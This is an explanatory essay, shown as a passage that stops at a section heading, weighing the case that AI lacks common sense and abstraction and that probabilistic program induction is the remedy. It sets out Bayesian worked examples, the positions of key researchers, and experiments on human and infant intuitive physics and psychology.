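# Does AI lack common sense and abstraction? The case for probabilistic program induction and the evidence for and against it

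## What is claimed, and the ideas needed to judge it

In AI and cognitive science, common sense is the everyday knowledge and inference about objects, people and situations that nearly every adult has. For example, adults know that a glass that slides off a table will fall, and they infer that someone patting all their pockets has probably lost something. Abstraction is finding the general rule or structure behind particular cases and applying it to cases that look different. For about two decades, a group of researchers, many of them connected with the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum at MIT, has argued that both abilities come from one source, which mainstream AI lacks.

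Their case joins three claims:

1. People reason about everyday life with structured generative models, meaning explicit accounts, built from parts such as objects, causes and goals, of how the things they observe come about.
2. Deep learning does not acquire such models.
3. The way to get them is to infer small probabilistic programs from sparse data.

It helps to keep the claims about people, deep learning and the remedy separate, because any of them can be true while the others are false. Perhaps people do reason with structured models, and a large enough network ends up with them too. Perhaps networks lack such models, and the remedy is for engineers to write the rules by hand. Program induction might also be a good way to build machines but a poor description of the human mind.

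### Networks, generative models and Bayes' rule

A neural network is a large set of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit's activity depends on the weighted sum of its inputs, and training adjusts the weights gradually until the network's outputs are right. Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers. A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of text, and a reasoning model has had further training to work through problems step by step before it answers. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, note that the basic idea of neural networks has not changed since the beginning. The scale has grown, however. Modern networks can have trillions of weights, and language models train on trillions of words or word-pieces, while a human learner is thought to need 10 to 100 million words.

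That recipe does not specify objects, causes or goals. If a network comes to represent them, it does so because representing them improved its predictions. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and the claim about deep learning is that it does not.

The rival picture starts from a question that Tenenbaum, Kemp and colleagues (2011), in *How to Grow a Mind*, treat as central to cognitive science, which is how people learn so much from so little. A two-year-old can learn the word "horse" from a few examples, although countless sets of objects contain those examples, so something other than the data must narrow the choice. Tenenbaum and colleagues attribute this narrowing to a generative model, which describes how the observations are produced, including causes nobody sees directly. On this account, people learn from an observation by working backwards to its causes.

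Bayes' rule says how. A hypothesis *h* has a prior probability *P(h)*, its plausibility before the data arrive. Its likelihood *P(d | h)* is how strongly it predicts the data *d*. Its posterior probability *P(h | d)* is its plausibility afterwards:

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses being considered, so the posteriors add up to one. Tenenbaum and colleagues illustrate the rule with a man who coughs and might have a cold, lung disease or heartburn. Heartburn is common but doesn't make coughing likely, so it has a low likelihood. Lung disease makes coughing likely but is uncommon, so it has a low prior. A cold is common and makes coughing likely, so it has the highest posterior.

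The same reasoning applies to the child learning "horse". If the word meant "animal", three random examples would be unlikely to all be horses, which lowers the likelihood of that hypothesis. "All horses except Clydesdales" predicts the examples well, but it is an odd meaning for a common word, so its prior is low.

### A tug-of-war as a program

A probabilistic program is computer code that makes random choices and so defines a probability distribution over what could happen. Here is a very small one, in plain words:

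```
strong(player):  toss a fair coin once for each player and remember the result
winner(x, y):    if only one of the two is strong, that player wins
                 otherwise toss a fair coin between them
```

Each run of the program produces one possible tournament. We can reason from evidence by running it many times, discarding the runs that don't match what happened, and counting how often each possible answer occurs in the rest.

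Suppose A beats B, and that before the match each player had a 1/2 chance of being strong. If A is strong, A always beats a weak B and beats a strong B half the time, so the likelihood of the win is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. If A is weak, A can beat only a weak B, and does so half the time, so the likelihood is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The priors for A being strong or weak are equal and cancel, so the posterior probability that A is strong is (3/4) / (3/4 + 1/4) = 3/4.

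Now suppose B had earlier beaten C. By the previous calculation, B is strong with probability 3/4 before facing A. A strong A then wins with probability 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 5/8, and a weak A with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. The posterior probability that A is strong is (5/8) / (5/8 + 1/8) = 5/6. B's win over C has raised this estimate from 3/4, even though A took no part in that match, and a sensible spectator would also rate A more highly because of it. The program has no explicit rule that beating a winner counts for more. The effect follows from two lines of code, which also cover any number of players and any fixture list.

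The published version, in Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg's *Concepts in a Probabilistic Language of Thought*, is more detailed. The program draws each player's strength from a bell curve and adds up strengths within a team. Players are lazy in a tenth of their games, and then they perform at half strength. When people rated players from the results of Ping-Pong tournaments, their average ratings correlated with the program's at 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. In a second experiment, a truthful commentator revealed that a certain player had been lazy in one game. With that fact added to its evidence and its definitions unchanged, the program produced ratings that correlated with people's at 0.97.

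These fits are impressive, but they concern inference within a given program. The experimenters gave participants much of that program in the instructions, telling them that strength stays fixed from game to game and that every player has a 10 percent chance of underperforming.

Program induction is the harder task of inferring the program itself from examples. Suppose a learner doesn't know what decides a tug-of-war and considers two programs, the one above and one that ignores strength and tosses a coin for every match. Give each a prior of 1/2, and let A beat B three times out of three. Under the coin program, this result has probability 1/8. Under the strength program, A is strong and B weak with probability 1/4, and then three wins are certain; the two are evenly matched with probability 1/2, and then three wins have probability 1/8. The total probability of three wins under the strength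 program is therefore 1/4 + 1/16 = 5/16, and its posterior is (5/16) / (5/16 + 2/16) = 5/7. If the learner initially thought the coin program twice as plausible because it is shorter, the posterior for the strength program would be 5/9.

Both tasks use Bayes' rule, but the hypotheses are facts about players in the first and whole programs in the second. Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum count this as a main attraction of the approach in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, because one language can express both the reasoning and the learning.

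The sum was easy only because both candidates were already given. In general, a person or program has to come up with the candidates, and the number of possibilities grows very quickly. Tenenbaum and colleagues estimate that 16 variables, such as diseases and symptoms, allow roughly 10<sup>46</sup> different networks of cause and effect. Knowing that causes run only from diseases to symptoms cuts this to about 10<sup>23</sup>. Also knowing which variables are the diseases cuts it to about 10<sup>18</sup>, which is still far too many to check one at a time.

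Builders of induction systems can make the search manageable in several ways. They can restrict it to a domain-specific language, a small programming language whose basic operations suit one kind of problem. They can add a proposer, a component that suggests promising candidates for another component to score. Or they can use amortised inference, which trains a network to approximate the result of the slow calculation in one quick pass. Each method adds knowledge to the system, and much of the argument over program induction as a remedy is about where that knowledge comes from.

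### From McCarthy's advice taker to world models

The ambition is nearly as old as the field. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, proposed an "advice taker" in *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959), a paper he presented at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958. A progress report by McCarthy and Minsky describes the advice taker as a system that people could instruct in declarative as well as imperative sentences, giving it facts as well as orders. A later remark from McCarthy's website, quoted in a historical bibliography, suggests that the paper may have been the first to treat common-sense reasoning as the key to AI.

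If facts have to be entered as sentences, someone has to write them. The Cyc project, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984, attempted this on a large scale, with staff entering everyday facts and rules by hand in a logical language. The project was difficult because there were so many facts to enter, and because this kind of logic treats statements as certain, while people make everyday judgments with varying degrees of confidence. Neural networks, which returned to prominence in the same decade, handled noisy evidence well. But they stored their knowledge in numerical weights, with no obvious way to represent a general rule, such as one that applies to any player in any tournament.

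In 2011, *How to Grow a Mind* proposed avoiding the choice between structured representations and statistics by doing statistics over structured representations. The paper acknowledged that capturing the full content of people's intuitive physics and psychology seemed to require general-purpose programs, and that it was "not at all clear" how to constrain learning over anything so flexible.

Deep learning then advanced faster than any of this. Each generation of language models revived the dispute, usually over an everyday question that the previous generation had got wrong. By the mid-2020s, people in the debate had begun calling the missing ingredient a "world model", meaning a system's internal account of how its surroundings work and change. Fortune (2026) reported that some of the people who created modern AI were now working on that one problem, and Marketplace (2025) listed Fei-Fei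 Li, Yann LeCun and Google among those pursuing it, each in a somewhat different way.

### Who holds what

Several of the main figures no longer stand where they did.

- Tenenbaum and Kevin Ellis, a computer scientist at Cornell, still hold that people infer programs by something close to Bayes' rule, but they have handed the job of proposing candidates to a neural network. In the model of Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, a language model suggests hypotheses, each written as a short description plus Python code, and Bayesian inference weighs them.
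- Brenden Lake has moved furthest. With Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum he gave the case its best-known demonstration in 2015: Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, modelled concepts as simple probabilistic programs learnable from one example and called deep learning data-hungry. Ten years later he and the other authors of *Whither symbols* argued that modern networks match people well enough to undermine the old argument for symbols in the mind.
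- Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the best-known critic of pure deep learning, wants people to program some of the rules of the world in, according to Marketplace. That is agreement about deep learning and a different remedy.
- Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who has often written with Marcus, has long worked on representing everyday physical and social knowledge explicitly, and has collected cases where language models go wrong on it.
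- François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles that became the standard test of abstraction, wrote with Mike Knoop that deep learning was not enough to beat them; Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, give the recipe in the title. The programs he has in mind need not be probabilistic. In January 2025 the pair founded a company on that bet, as The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI* recounts.
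- Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, has concentrated on measurement, arguing that a high score on a puzzle does not show that a model used the abstraction the puzzle's designer had in mind.
- Those who expect trained networks to suffice include connectionists such as the psychologist James McClelland, who have argued since the 1980s that learned weights can do the work of explicit rules. LeCun sides with them on learning but not on text: he expects a world model to come from training on video and other sensory data.

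Lake's current work shows how much the camps now overlap. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues, including Lake, have a language model write probabilistic programs for more than 10,000 invented scenarios, use them to compute the Bayesian answers, and train other language models to give those answers directly. After training, these models reason without the programs.

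### What each kind of evidence can settle

Theoretical arguments can show that learning from a few examples requires strong prior expectations. It is much harder to show with such arguments that those expectations must take the form of a program, or that training on enough data could never produce them.

Experiments with people can test the claim about people but cannot fully settle it, because a program can predict human judgments almost perfectly even if nothing in the brain runs it. Goodman and colleagues accept this. Their hypothesis concerns what concepts represent and which inferences they allow, and leaves the underlying process open. Griffiths and colleagues make a similar distinction, keeping symbolic models as descriptions of the problems minds have to solve while proposing networks as the better account of how minds solve them. Infants have very early expectations about objects,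 agents, number and space, which psychologists call core knowledge. These suggest that people do not start from nothing, but they do not establish what a machine must start from.

Working systems show that program induction can succeed on at least some tasks. How much of that success is due to induction depends on what the builders supplied, since a domain-specific language well matched to the task may already contain most of the answer. Failures are also hard to interpret, because the language may have been able to express the right program while the search was too slow to find it.

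Tests of AI models can refute an unqualified claim that trained networks cannot do something. A failed test is weaker evidence for such a claim, because it may apply only to that year's model. Interpreting a passed test requires knowing about the harness, the software around the model that controls what it remembers and which tools it may use. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar games, and 99% with a different harness, while keeping compact symbolic notes on how each game worked. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" and added that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was. He has a point about the usefulness of symbolic models, but a trained network wrote these, which counts against at least the blanket claim about deep learning.

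Only studies of what trained networks contain can address that claim directly. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) found that they could replace a network's internal encoding with an explicit symbolic formula and leave its behaviour largely unchanged. They also edited the encoding of a sentence so that "clever" described the lawyer instead of the doctor, and the network responded as if it had read the altered sentence. Such interventions matter because a network may never use a structure that an investigator can detect in it. Still, tracking who is clever in a sentence is very different from having a causal model of a kitchen or a quarrel, so evidence of the first is not automatically evidence of the second.

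## The theoretical arguments and the replies to them

Both sides accept that a learner needs prior knowledge to generalise from a few examples. The "no free lunch" theorems show that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so a method that does well on human problems must already favour the kinds of answer those problems have. The two sides disagree about what form this prior knowledge takes and where it comes from.

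### Why four numbers can be enough

The standard worked example is the "number game". In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum asked people to imagine a short computer program that answers yes or no to each whole number up to 100. They saw a few randomly chosen numbers that get a yes and had to judge which others would.

Say the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64. "Powers of two" covers six numbers in the range (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), and "even numbers" covers 50. If the rule is powers of two, a random draw produces each of those six with probability 1/6. If the rule is even numbers, each has probability 1/50. For four independent draws, the ratio of the likelihoods is

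$$\frac{P(16, 8, 2, 64 \mid \text{powers of two})}{P(16, 8, 2, 64 \mid \text{even})} = \frac{(1/6)^4}{(1/50)^4} = \left(\frac{50}{6}\right)^4 \approx 4{,}800$$

Put another way, four random even numbers would all happen to be powers of two only about once in 4,800 tries.

Suppose the prior odds are 10 to 1 in favour of "even numbers", because it is the more familiar idea. Each example multiplies the odds for powers of two by 50/6. After 16 alone, the odds still favour "even numbers" by 1.2 to 1, but after all four examples they favour powers of two by about 480 to 1.

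Tenenbaum calls this the size principle. A hypothesis that covers |*h*| numbers gives *n* consistent examples a likelihood of 1/|*h*|<sup>*n*</sup>, so smaller hypotheses get a higher likelihood, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. To judge a new number, the learner averages over the hypotheses, weighting each by its posterior probability. With only these two hypotheses, the probability that 24 belongs is about 55 percent after the first example and 0.2 percent after the fourth. The same calculation therefore leaves the learner unsure of the rule after one example and nearly certain of it after four, much as people are.

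This calculation assumes that the examples are drawn at random from the concept. If learners had picked the four numbers themselves and been told yes each time, those answers would have been certain under both rules, and the odds would still be 10 to 1 for "even". Everyday examples often fall between these two cases. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) describes a model of people's answers in which each example counts as weaker evidence than in the ideal calculation. At half the weight per example, the odds against "even" would drop from 480 to 1 to about 7 to 1.

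### Short programs and long searches

On its own, the size principle would favour absurd rules. "Exactly 2, 8, 16 and 64" covers only four numbers, so its likelihood is about five times that of "powers of two", and only the prior can count against it. Tenenbaum left such rules out of his model, which considers 5,083 hypotheses: all the intervals of consecutive numbers, plus a few dozen mathematical properties such as squares, primes and multiples of small numbers. But a fixed list contains only what its author thought of. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) points out that even the single number 16 fits infinitely many concepts, including "97 and 16".

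A programming language can replace the list. It generates an unlimited number of rules from a limited set of basic operations, called primitives. It also provides a natural simplicity prior, which makes longer programs less probable. Suppose there are 20 primitives, all equally likely at each step, so that each extra primitive divides a program's prior by 20. If turning "powers of two" into "powers of two except 4 and 32" takes three more primitives, the prior falls by a factor of 8,000, which far outweighs the fivefold gain in likelihood. Because the prior penalises rules that merely list the data and the likelihood penalises rules that are too broad, the right rule can become the most probable after a few examples, even if nobody had thought of it beforehand.

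However, a program's length depends on the language it is written in. "Powers of two" is a shorter program in a language with a primitive for powers than in one with only addition. For any two general-purpose languages, the shortest programs that produce the same data differ in length by at most a fixed amount, which is the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That amount is negligible when there is a lot of data, but with only four numbers it can determine which program is shortest. The argument for learning from few examples therefore needs a language that already suits the problem and an explanation of where that language came from.

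Search is a separate difficulty. Sequences of 10 primitives chosen from 20 make 20<sup>10</sup>, or about 10<sup>13</sup>, candidates. If each example favours the right program over every rival by a factor of at least 50/6, as above, 15 examples are enough to overcome a prior of one in 10<sup>13</sup>. But a computer that checks a million candidates a second needs about four months to check them all. With sequences of 11 it needs six and a half years, and a computer ten times as fast would still take longer than four months. The number of examples required grows roughly in proportion to the program's length, whereas each added primitive multiplies the search time by 20.

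Supporters of program induction accept that searching for programs is hard. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) wrote that finding even one highly probable program is often intractable. They suspected that people sometimes have no clever solution either, since children can take years to arrive at a new theory. But players work out the rules of a new game so quickly that something seems to guide their guesses. The form of the question may be part of that guidance, since someone who doesn't know what year Lincoln was born still knows that "20 inches" is wrong.

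In a machine, a neural network can guide the search by proposing programs to try. Reducing the language from 20 primitives to 10 also cuts the search time from four months to under three hours.

### The five ingredients

The same paper by Lake and colleagues also gives the broadest statement of what deep learning was supposed to lack. One of its main examples is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. A network called DQN, which learned from the screen's pixels and the score, played for 924 hours and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional who had practised for about two hours. Later versions nearly matched the professional's score but also needed a great deal of practice. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play and equalled the professional within 20 minutes. The test was informal, but the difference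 is hard to dismiss. People can also switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, whereas DQN would have needed retraining.

Lake and colleagues attributed the difference to five ingredients, and in each case made an assumption about networks.

| Ingredient | What it gives people | Assumption about networks |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitive physics | They expect objects to persist and stay solid. They can predict whether a tower of blocks will fall, and what would change if some blocks were glued together. | A network trained on moving images may not learn about objects and forces in a way that carries over to new kinds of scene. |
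| Intuitive psychology | They explain actions by goals and beliefs. Blocking someone's way to a box is helpful if the box holds something harmful. | A network trained only to predict will probably learn surface cues instead of goals and beliefs. |
| Compositionality | They build new concepts out of familiar parts and relations. | Networks do this only to a limited extent, without explicit objects and relations. |
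| Causality | They model the process that produced what they see. | Ordinary training gives a network no incentive to find the true process. |
| Learning to learn | Earlier tasks make the next one quicker to learn. | Practice on many tasks may not be enough unless the network represents them in a compositional and causal form. |

An obvious objection is that people bring years of experience to Frostbite, while DQN started from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that their point was that people never start from scratch. They also declined to say whether the ingredients are innate or learned. But if experience can supply them, a network with enough experience might acquire them too. Ruling that out requires a stronger premise. Lake and colleagues suggested, without proof, that adjusting the weights of a fixed network might never produce such representations, however much data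 there is, because evolution could also change the structure of the brain, while only human researchers change the structure of a network. The claim that deep learning *cannot* acquire structured models depends on this premise far more than on DQN's scores.

In *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (2017), a commentary from the AI company DeepMind, Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues accepted the list of ingredients but wanted machines to learn them. They argued that researchers can write models of physics and psychology by hand because mature sciences describe those subjects, but that there is no comparable theory of conversation, Japanese cuisine or ice skating. Lake and colleagues had complained that a rival network needed extensive pretraining. Botvinick and colleagues replied that the hand-built model also depended on pretraining, in the form of its designer's experience.

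The commentary accepted some built-in knowledge. Image-recognition networks have long had a built-in assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in the picture. Networks with general assumptions about objects and relations had already predicted the motion of systems with more or fewer objects than those in their training data. So the two groups differed mainly over how specific the built-in knowledge should be, and the commentary has held up well on that question. Language models can now converse fluently and discuss Japanese cooking, although nobody built a model of conversation or of Japanese cooking into them. This counts against hand-building as the general remedy, but fluent conversation doesn't show whether a language model has causal models of what it discusses.

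In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) drew a similar conclusion from 70 years of AI research. He argued that general methods that exploit computation eventually win by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers rely on human knowledge because it brings results sooner, within the span of a typical project. This is a generalisation from history, so it cannot establish that the next hand-built idea will fail. It is also a stronger argument against hand-chosen primitives than against programs, since a program search can use extra computation too. However, cheaper computation does little for blind search when each primitive added to a program multiplies the computation needed by 20.

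### John and the girl

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn made an older argument that does not depend on how much data a learner needs. They observed that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English by memorising a huge phrase book might know one sentence and not the other, but real speakers are never like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the same is true of thought, since people who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.

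Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity. They explained it by saying that the two thoughts, like the two sentences, consist of the same parts in different arrangements. On this view, the mind must have something like a language of thought, with its own grammar. They expected animals to show systematicity too, and were willing to bet that any animal able to learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle could also learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

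The premise about neural networks is that their internal representations have no such parts. For example, a network might have one unit for "John as the one who loves" and another for "John as the one who is loved". Nothing would link the two units, so the network could easily have one without the other, and any systematicity would be accidental.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, rejected Fodor and Pylyshyn's premise, because researchers had already made numerous attempts to give networks structured representations. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already argued that a network could implement a symbol system, just as a computer's circuits do, but that the symbols would then explain the thinking and the network would be only the hardware. Aydede's *Language of Thought* describes how some defenders of networks, such as the cognitive scientist Paul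 Smolensky, tried to meet the challenge with networks that have a combinatorial syntax and processes sensitive to it. Their position is awkward because the more such a network succeeds, the more it resembles what Fodor and Pylyshyn said the mind must contain.

That matters for the philosophy of mind but much less for the claim about deep learning. If training alone gives a network representations with reusable parts, deep learning has produced the structure, whatever we call the result. The network whose sentence encoding McCoy and colleagues edited seems to have had such parts.

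Networks still differ from symbol systems because their systematicity depends on training and may be patchy, whereas a symbol system's grammar guarantees it. Griffiths and colleagues hold that modern networks do show compositionality and can produce endless new combinations. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) argues that neural networks still lack human-like systematic compositionality. Only tests of how networks handle new combinations can settle which is right.

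### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that high skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a system skill without intelligence in two ways. They can build in the answer, as with IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion through its programmers' intelligence. They can also supply unlimited data. Chollet's example is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar one in memory and repeats the action stored there. With enough examples it could master any video game, but it would have learned nothing useful for a different one.

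Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks, allowing for how far each task requires it to generalise. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Chollet made this precise with algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. He said other definitions may be equally valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that the whole intuitive notion of intelligence reduces to it.

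The definition alone does not count for or against neural networks. The case against them also assumes that deep learning resembles the lookup table and works only on inputs close to its training examples. Chollet thought the evidence in 2019 supported this assumption. He allowed that methods derived from deep learning might someday generalise more strongly, but said researchers would have to show this by measuring generalisation while accounting for data and prior knowledge.

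This accounting is difficult for language models. Suppose a model solves an unfamiliar puzzle from three examples. It has been very inefficient if the trillions of words in its training count as experience, but it may have been very efficient if they count as starting knowledge, like what a person inherits from evolution. Chollet argues that comparisons make sense only between systems with similar priors, which a person and a language model hardly have. His argument is still a good reason to test models on problems that neither they nor their developers have seen, but we can't use it to predict how well they will do.

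As a remedy, he proposed searching over programs in a language with core knowledge built in. But he did not expect the simplest program that fits the examples to generalise well, which is a reason not to rely on the simplicity prior alone.

### Bayesian answers without programs

Even if the right answer comes from weighing up programs, a system can learn to give it without containing any. In the two-rule number game, for example, a network could be trained over many millions of rounds. Each round picks a rule at random, with "even" ten times as likely as "powers of two", and draws four numbers from it. The network is shown these numbers and trained to predict whether another number, such as 24, belongs. Of the rounds in which the four numbers are 16, 8, 2 and 64, about 480 in every 481 come from powers of two. To minimize its average error, the network must therefore give 24 a probability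 of about 0.2 percent, which is the Bayesian answer. After training, it gives that answer in one quick pass, with no list of rules to check.

This is amortised inference. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) used it on more than a toy version, training a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to imitate Tenenbaum's full model. The two typically made very similar predictions. Lake and colleagues had themselves suggested that the brain might use amortised inference to think quickly.

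Meta-learning, or learning to learn, extends the idea. A network trains on a wide range of tasks until its weights encode how to approach a new one. It can then adapt to new examples through its memory or internal activity, without further changes to its weights. Botvinick and colleagues saw this as a way to give a network prior knowledge through learning instead of building it in by hand.

These methods show that a system can answer like a Bayesian reasoner over programs without having programs inside it. They are weaker as a defence of ordinary deep learning. In the number game, someone still had to write explicit rules to generate the training examples. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that the networks they discuss learned from data generated by symbolic systems, but add that human experience is full of such systems too. A network that succeeds on its training tasks may also still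 fail on a kind of rule that never came up in training.

The other general reply separates what a mind computes from how it does so, a distinction Goodman and colleagues also accept. Tenenbaum suggested that several brain processes might together approximate his ideal calculation. Hardly anyone thinks people run through 5,083 hypotheses when they see four numbers. There are also signs that they do something else, since their guesses depend on the order of the examples, but the ideal calculation's results do not. Piriyakulkij and colleagues model this effect by limiting how many hypotheses the learner keeps in mind.

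This reply defends the Bayesian account of people against the objection that no brain could do the calculations. But it also makes that account harder to use against neural networks, because if the theory concerns only which answers people reach, a network that reaches the same answers satisfies it equally well.

### What theory leaves undecided

No theorem establishes how much data and computation a network would need before ordinary training gave it models of objects, causes and goals, or whether any amount would be enough. We also cannot determine from theory how far such models would carry over to situations unlike the training data. For program induction, the main unknown is how much of the search a builder can remove without, in effect, supplying the answer. For people, we can calculate which conclusions a given prior and a set of examples would justify, but we need experiments to find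 out which priors people have and how closely their judgments follow the calculation.

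## Experiments with people

Like the Ping-Pong study, most tests of whether people reason with structured generative models correlate a program's answers with people's average answers over many cases. A high correlation means little by itself, because a crude rule of thumb can also produce one. Experimenters learn more by testing a rival account on the same cases and by measuring how much worse the program does when they remove part of it.

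### Falling towers and food trucks

*Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) proposed that people predict physical events with something like a video game's physics engine, which stores each object's shape, position and mass and moves the scene forward in small time steps. The proposed mental version is noisy. To judge whether a tower of blocks will fall, it runs the simulation many times. Before each run, it shifts every block slightly, because people can't see exactly where a block is, and it may add a slight push, like a breeze. Its answer is the proportion of blocks that fell, averaged over the runs.

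Thirteen people rated the stability of 60 ten-block towers, six times each. Their average ratings correlated with the noisy engine's at 0.92. Without the noise, the engine gives the physically correct answer, and the correlation dropped to 0.64. One tower would stand, but almost any small shift would bring it down. The noisy engine gave it almost no chance of standing, and people rated it among the least stable. People were right about only 66 percent of the towers, so to match their ratings the engine had to predict their mistakes as well as their correct answers.

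A good fit on one task could come from lucky settings, so Battaglia and colleagues asked new questions and kept the noise levels from the first task wherever they could. When ten people judged which way a tower would fall, their average answer was within 45 degrees of the engine's for 89 percent of the towers. When some blocks were ten times as heavy as others, people took the difference into account, and an engine that ignored mass fitted their judgments much worse. In the last task, people imagined someone bumping a table and judged whether more red or more yellow blocks would land on the floor. A rival account based only on visible features, such as the blocks' heights and positions, did worse than the engine in every experiment.

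*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) did the same for intuitive psychology. In its main example, a student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one.

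There are six ways to rank three trucks. By walking past the Korean truck, the student shows that he likes at least one of the others better. By turning back, he shows that he prefers Korean to Lebanese. The only ranking left is Mexican first, Korean second and Lebanese last. He must also have thought that the Mexican truck might be around the corner. Participants drew both conclusions, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

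The model reaches them by running a planner in reverse. Let *s* be the true position of the trucks, *v* what the student sees, *b* and *b′* his beliefs before and after looking, *d* his desires and *a* his action. Then

$$P(b, b', v, d, s \mid a) \propto P(a \mid b', d)\;P(b' \mid v, b)\;P(v \mid s)\;P(b, d, s)$$

The factors on the right-hand side represent, from left to right, the assumptions that he acts efficiently on his beliefs and desires, updates his beliefs sensibly, and sees whatever is in his line of sight. The last factor is the prior. The planner usually takes the best action but sometimes errs, at a rate the experimenters fitted to people's answers.

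Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 such scenes. In a second experiment, 176 people saw only the path of someone looking for a favourite food cart and had to work out where three hidden carts were. The table compares the full models from both studies with the alternatives.

| Judgment | Participants | Full model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the tower fall? | 13 | 0.92 | 0.64 (exact physics, no noise) |
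| Which way will it fall? | 10 | 0.80 | 0.61 (exact physics, no noise) |
| Which colour falls off the bumped table? | 10 | 0.89 | 0.68 (ignores obstacles on the table) |
| Which truck does the student want? | 16 | 0.91 | 0.75 (walking costs him nothing) |
| What did he expect to find? | 16 | 0.78 | 0.77 (motion cues only) |
| Where are the hidden carts? | 176 | 0.91 | 0.63 (his beliefs are always true) |

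The student's expectations are the exception, because a rule that maps his movements straight onto belief ratings, without a planner, matched them as well as the full model did. Baker and colleagues reply that the rule's predictions fell into two clusters with little variation within each, and that it needed a new set of 48 fitted weights for the hidden carts, where it still reached only 0.61. The ratings of desires differed mainly between seven broad types of scene, and within each type the full model's finer predictions had almost no relation to people's answers. Its score of 0.91 therefore reflects success on seven patterns more than on 73 separate scenes.

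### What infants expect

Baker and colleagues tested only adults and did not establish the age at which children can make such inferences. Infants can't give ratings, so researchers measure how long they look, on the assumption that infants look longer at events they did not expect. In one experiment in *Origins of Knowledge* (1992), Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues had four-month-olds watch a ball drop behind a screen. The infants looked longer when the screen was raised to reveal the ball on the floor, underneath a shelf that should have stopped it.

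Téglás and colleagues (2011) came closest to testing a probabilistic program against infants' behavior. Twelve-month-olds watched several objects bounce around in a container, most of them of one kind. A screen then hid the container, and one object came out through an opening at the bottom. After a very short delay, infants looked longer if the object had been far from the opening. After a longer delay, when any object could have reached the opening, they looked longer if the one that came out was of the rarer kind. A model that simulated the objects' possible paths predicted both results.

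Other findings are in dispute. In an experiment by Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), a screen swung backwards like a drawbridge, and five-month-olds looked longer when it seemed to pass through a box behind it. Rivera, Wakeley and Langer (1999) argued that infants simply prefer the larger movement. Baillargeon replied that control groups, who saw nothing in the screen's way, had shown no such preference. The same critics failed to reproduce Karen Wynn's 1992 finding that five-month-olds look longer when one doll plus one doll seems to make one. A 2017 meta-analysis by Christodoulou, Lac and Moore nevertheless found a modest effect across the published studies.

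The largest failure to replicate involved a choice test. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) reported that 26 of 28 infants reached for a puppet that had helped another up a hill rather than one that had hindered it. When 37 laboratories repeated the test with 567 infants, Lucca and colleagues (2025) found that 49 percent chose the helper, the rate expected from guessing. Whether infants understand false beliefs is similarly in doubt. Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) found that 15-month-olds looked longer when a woman reached for a toy in its true hiding place, although she had not seen it move there. Perner and Ruffman replied that the infants might only have learned to associate the woman, the toy and the place. Related eye-tracking tasks have since repeatedly failed to replicate, even with adults.

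The evidence is therefore strongest for expectations about solid, lasting objects and weaker for arithmetic, moral preference and false belief. But even with solid objects, an infant who expects the ball to stop at the shelf might be running a simulation or applying a single rule about solid things, and researchers can rarely tell which from looking times.

### Learning a rule from examples

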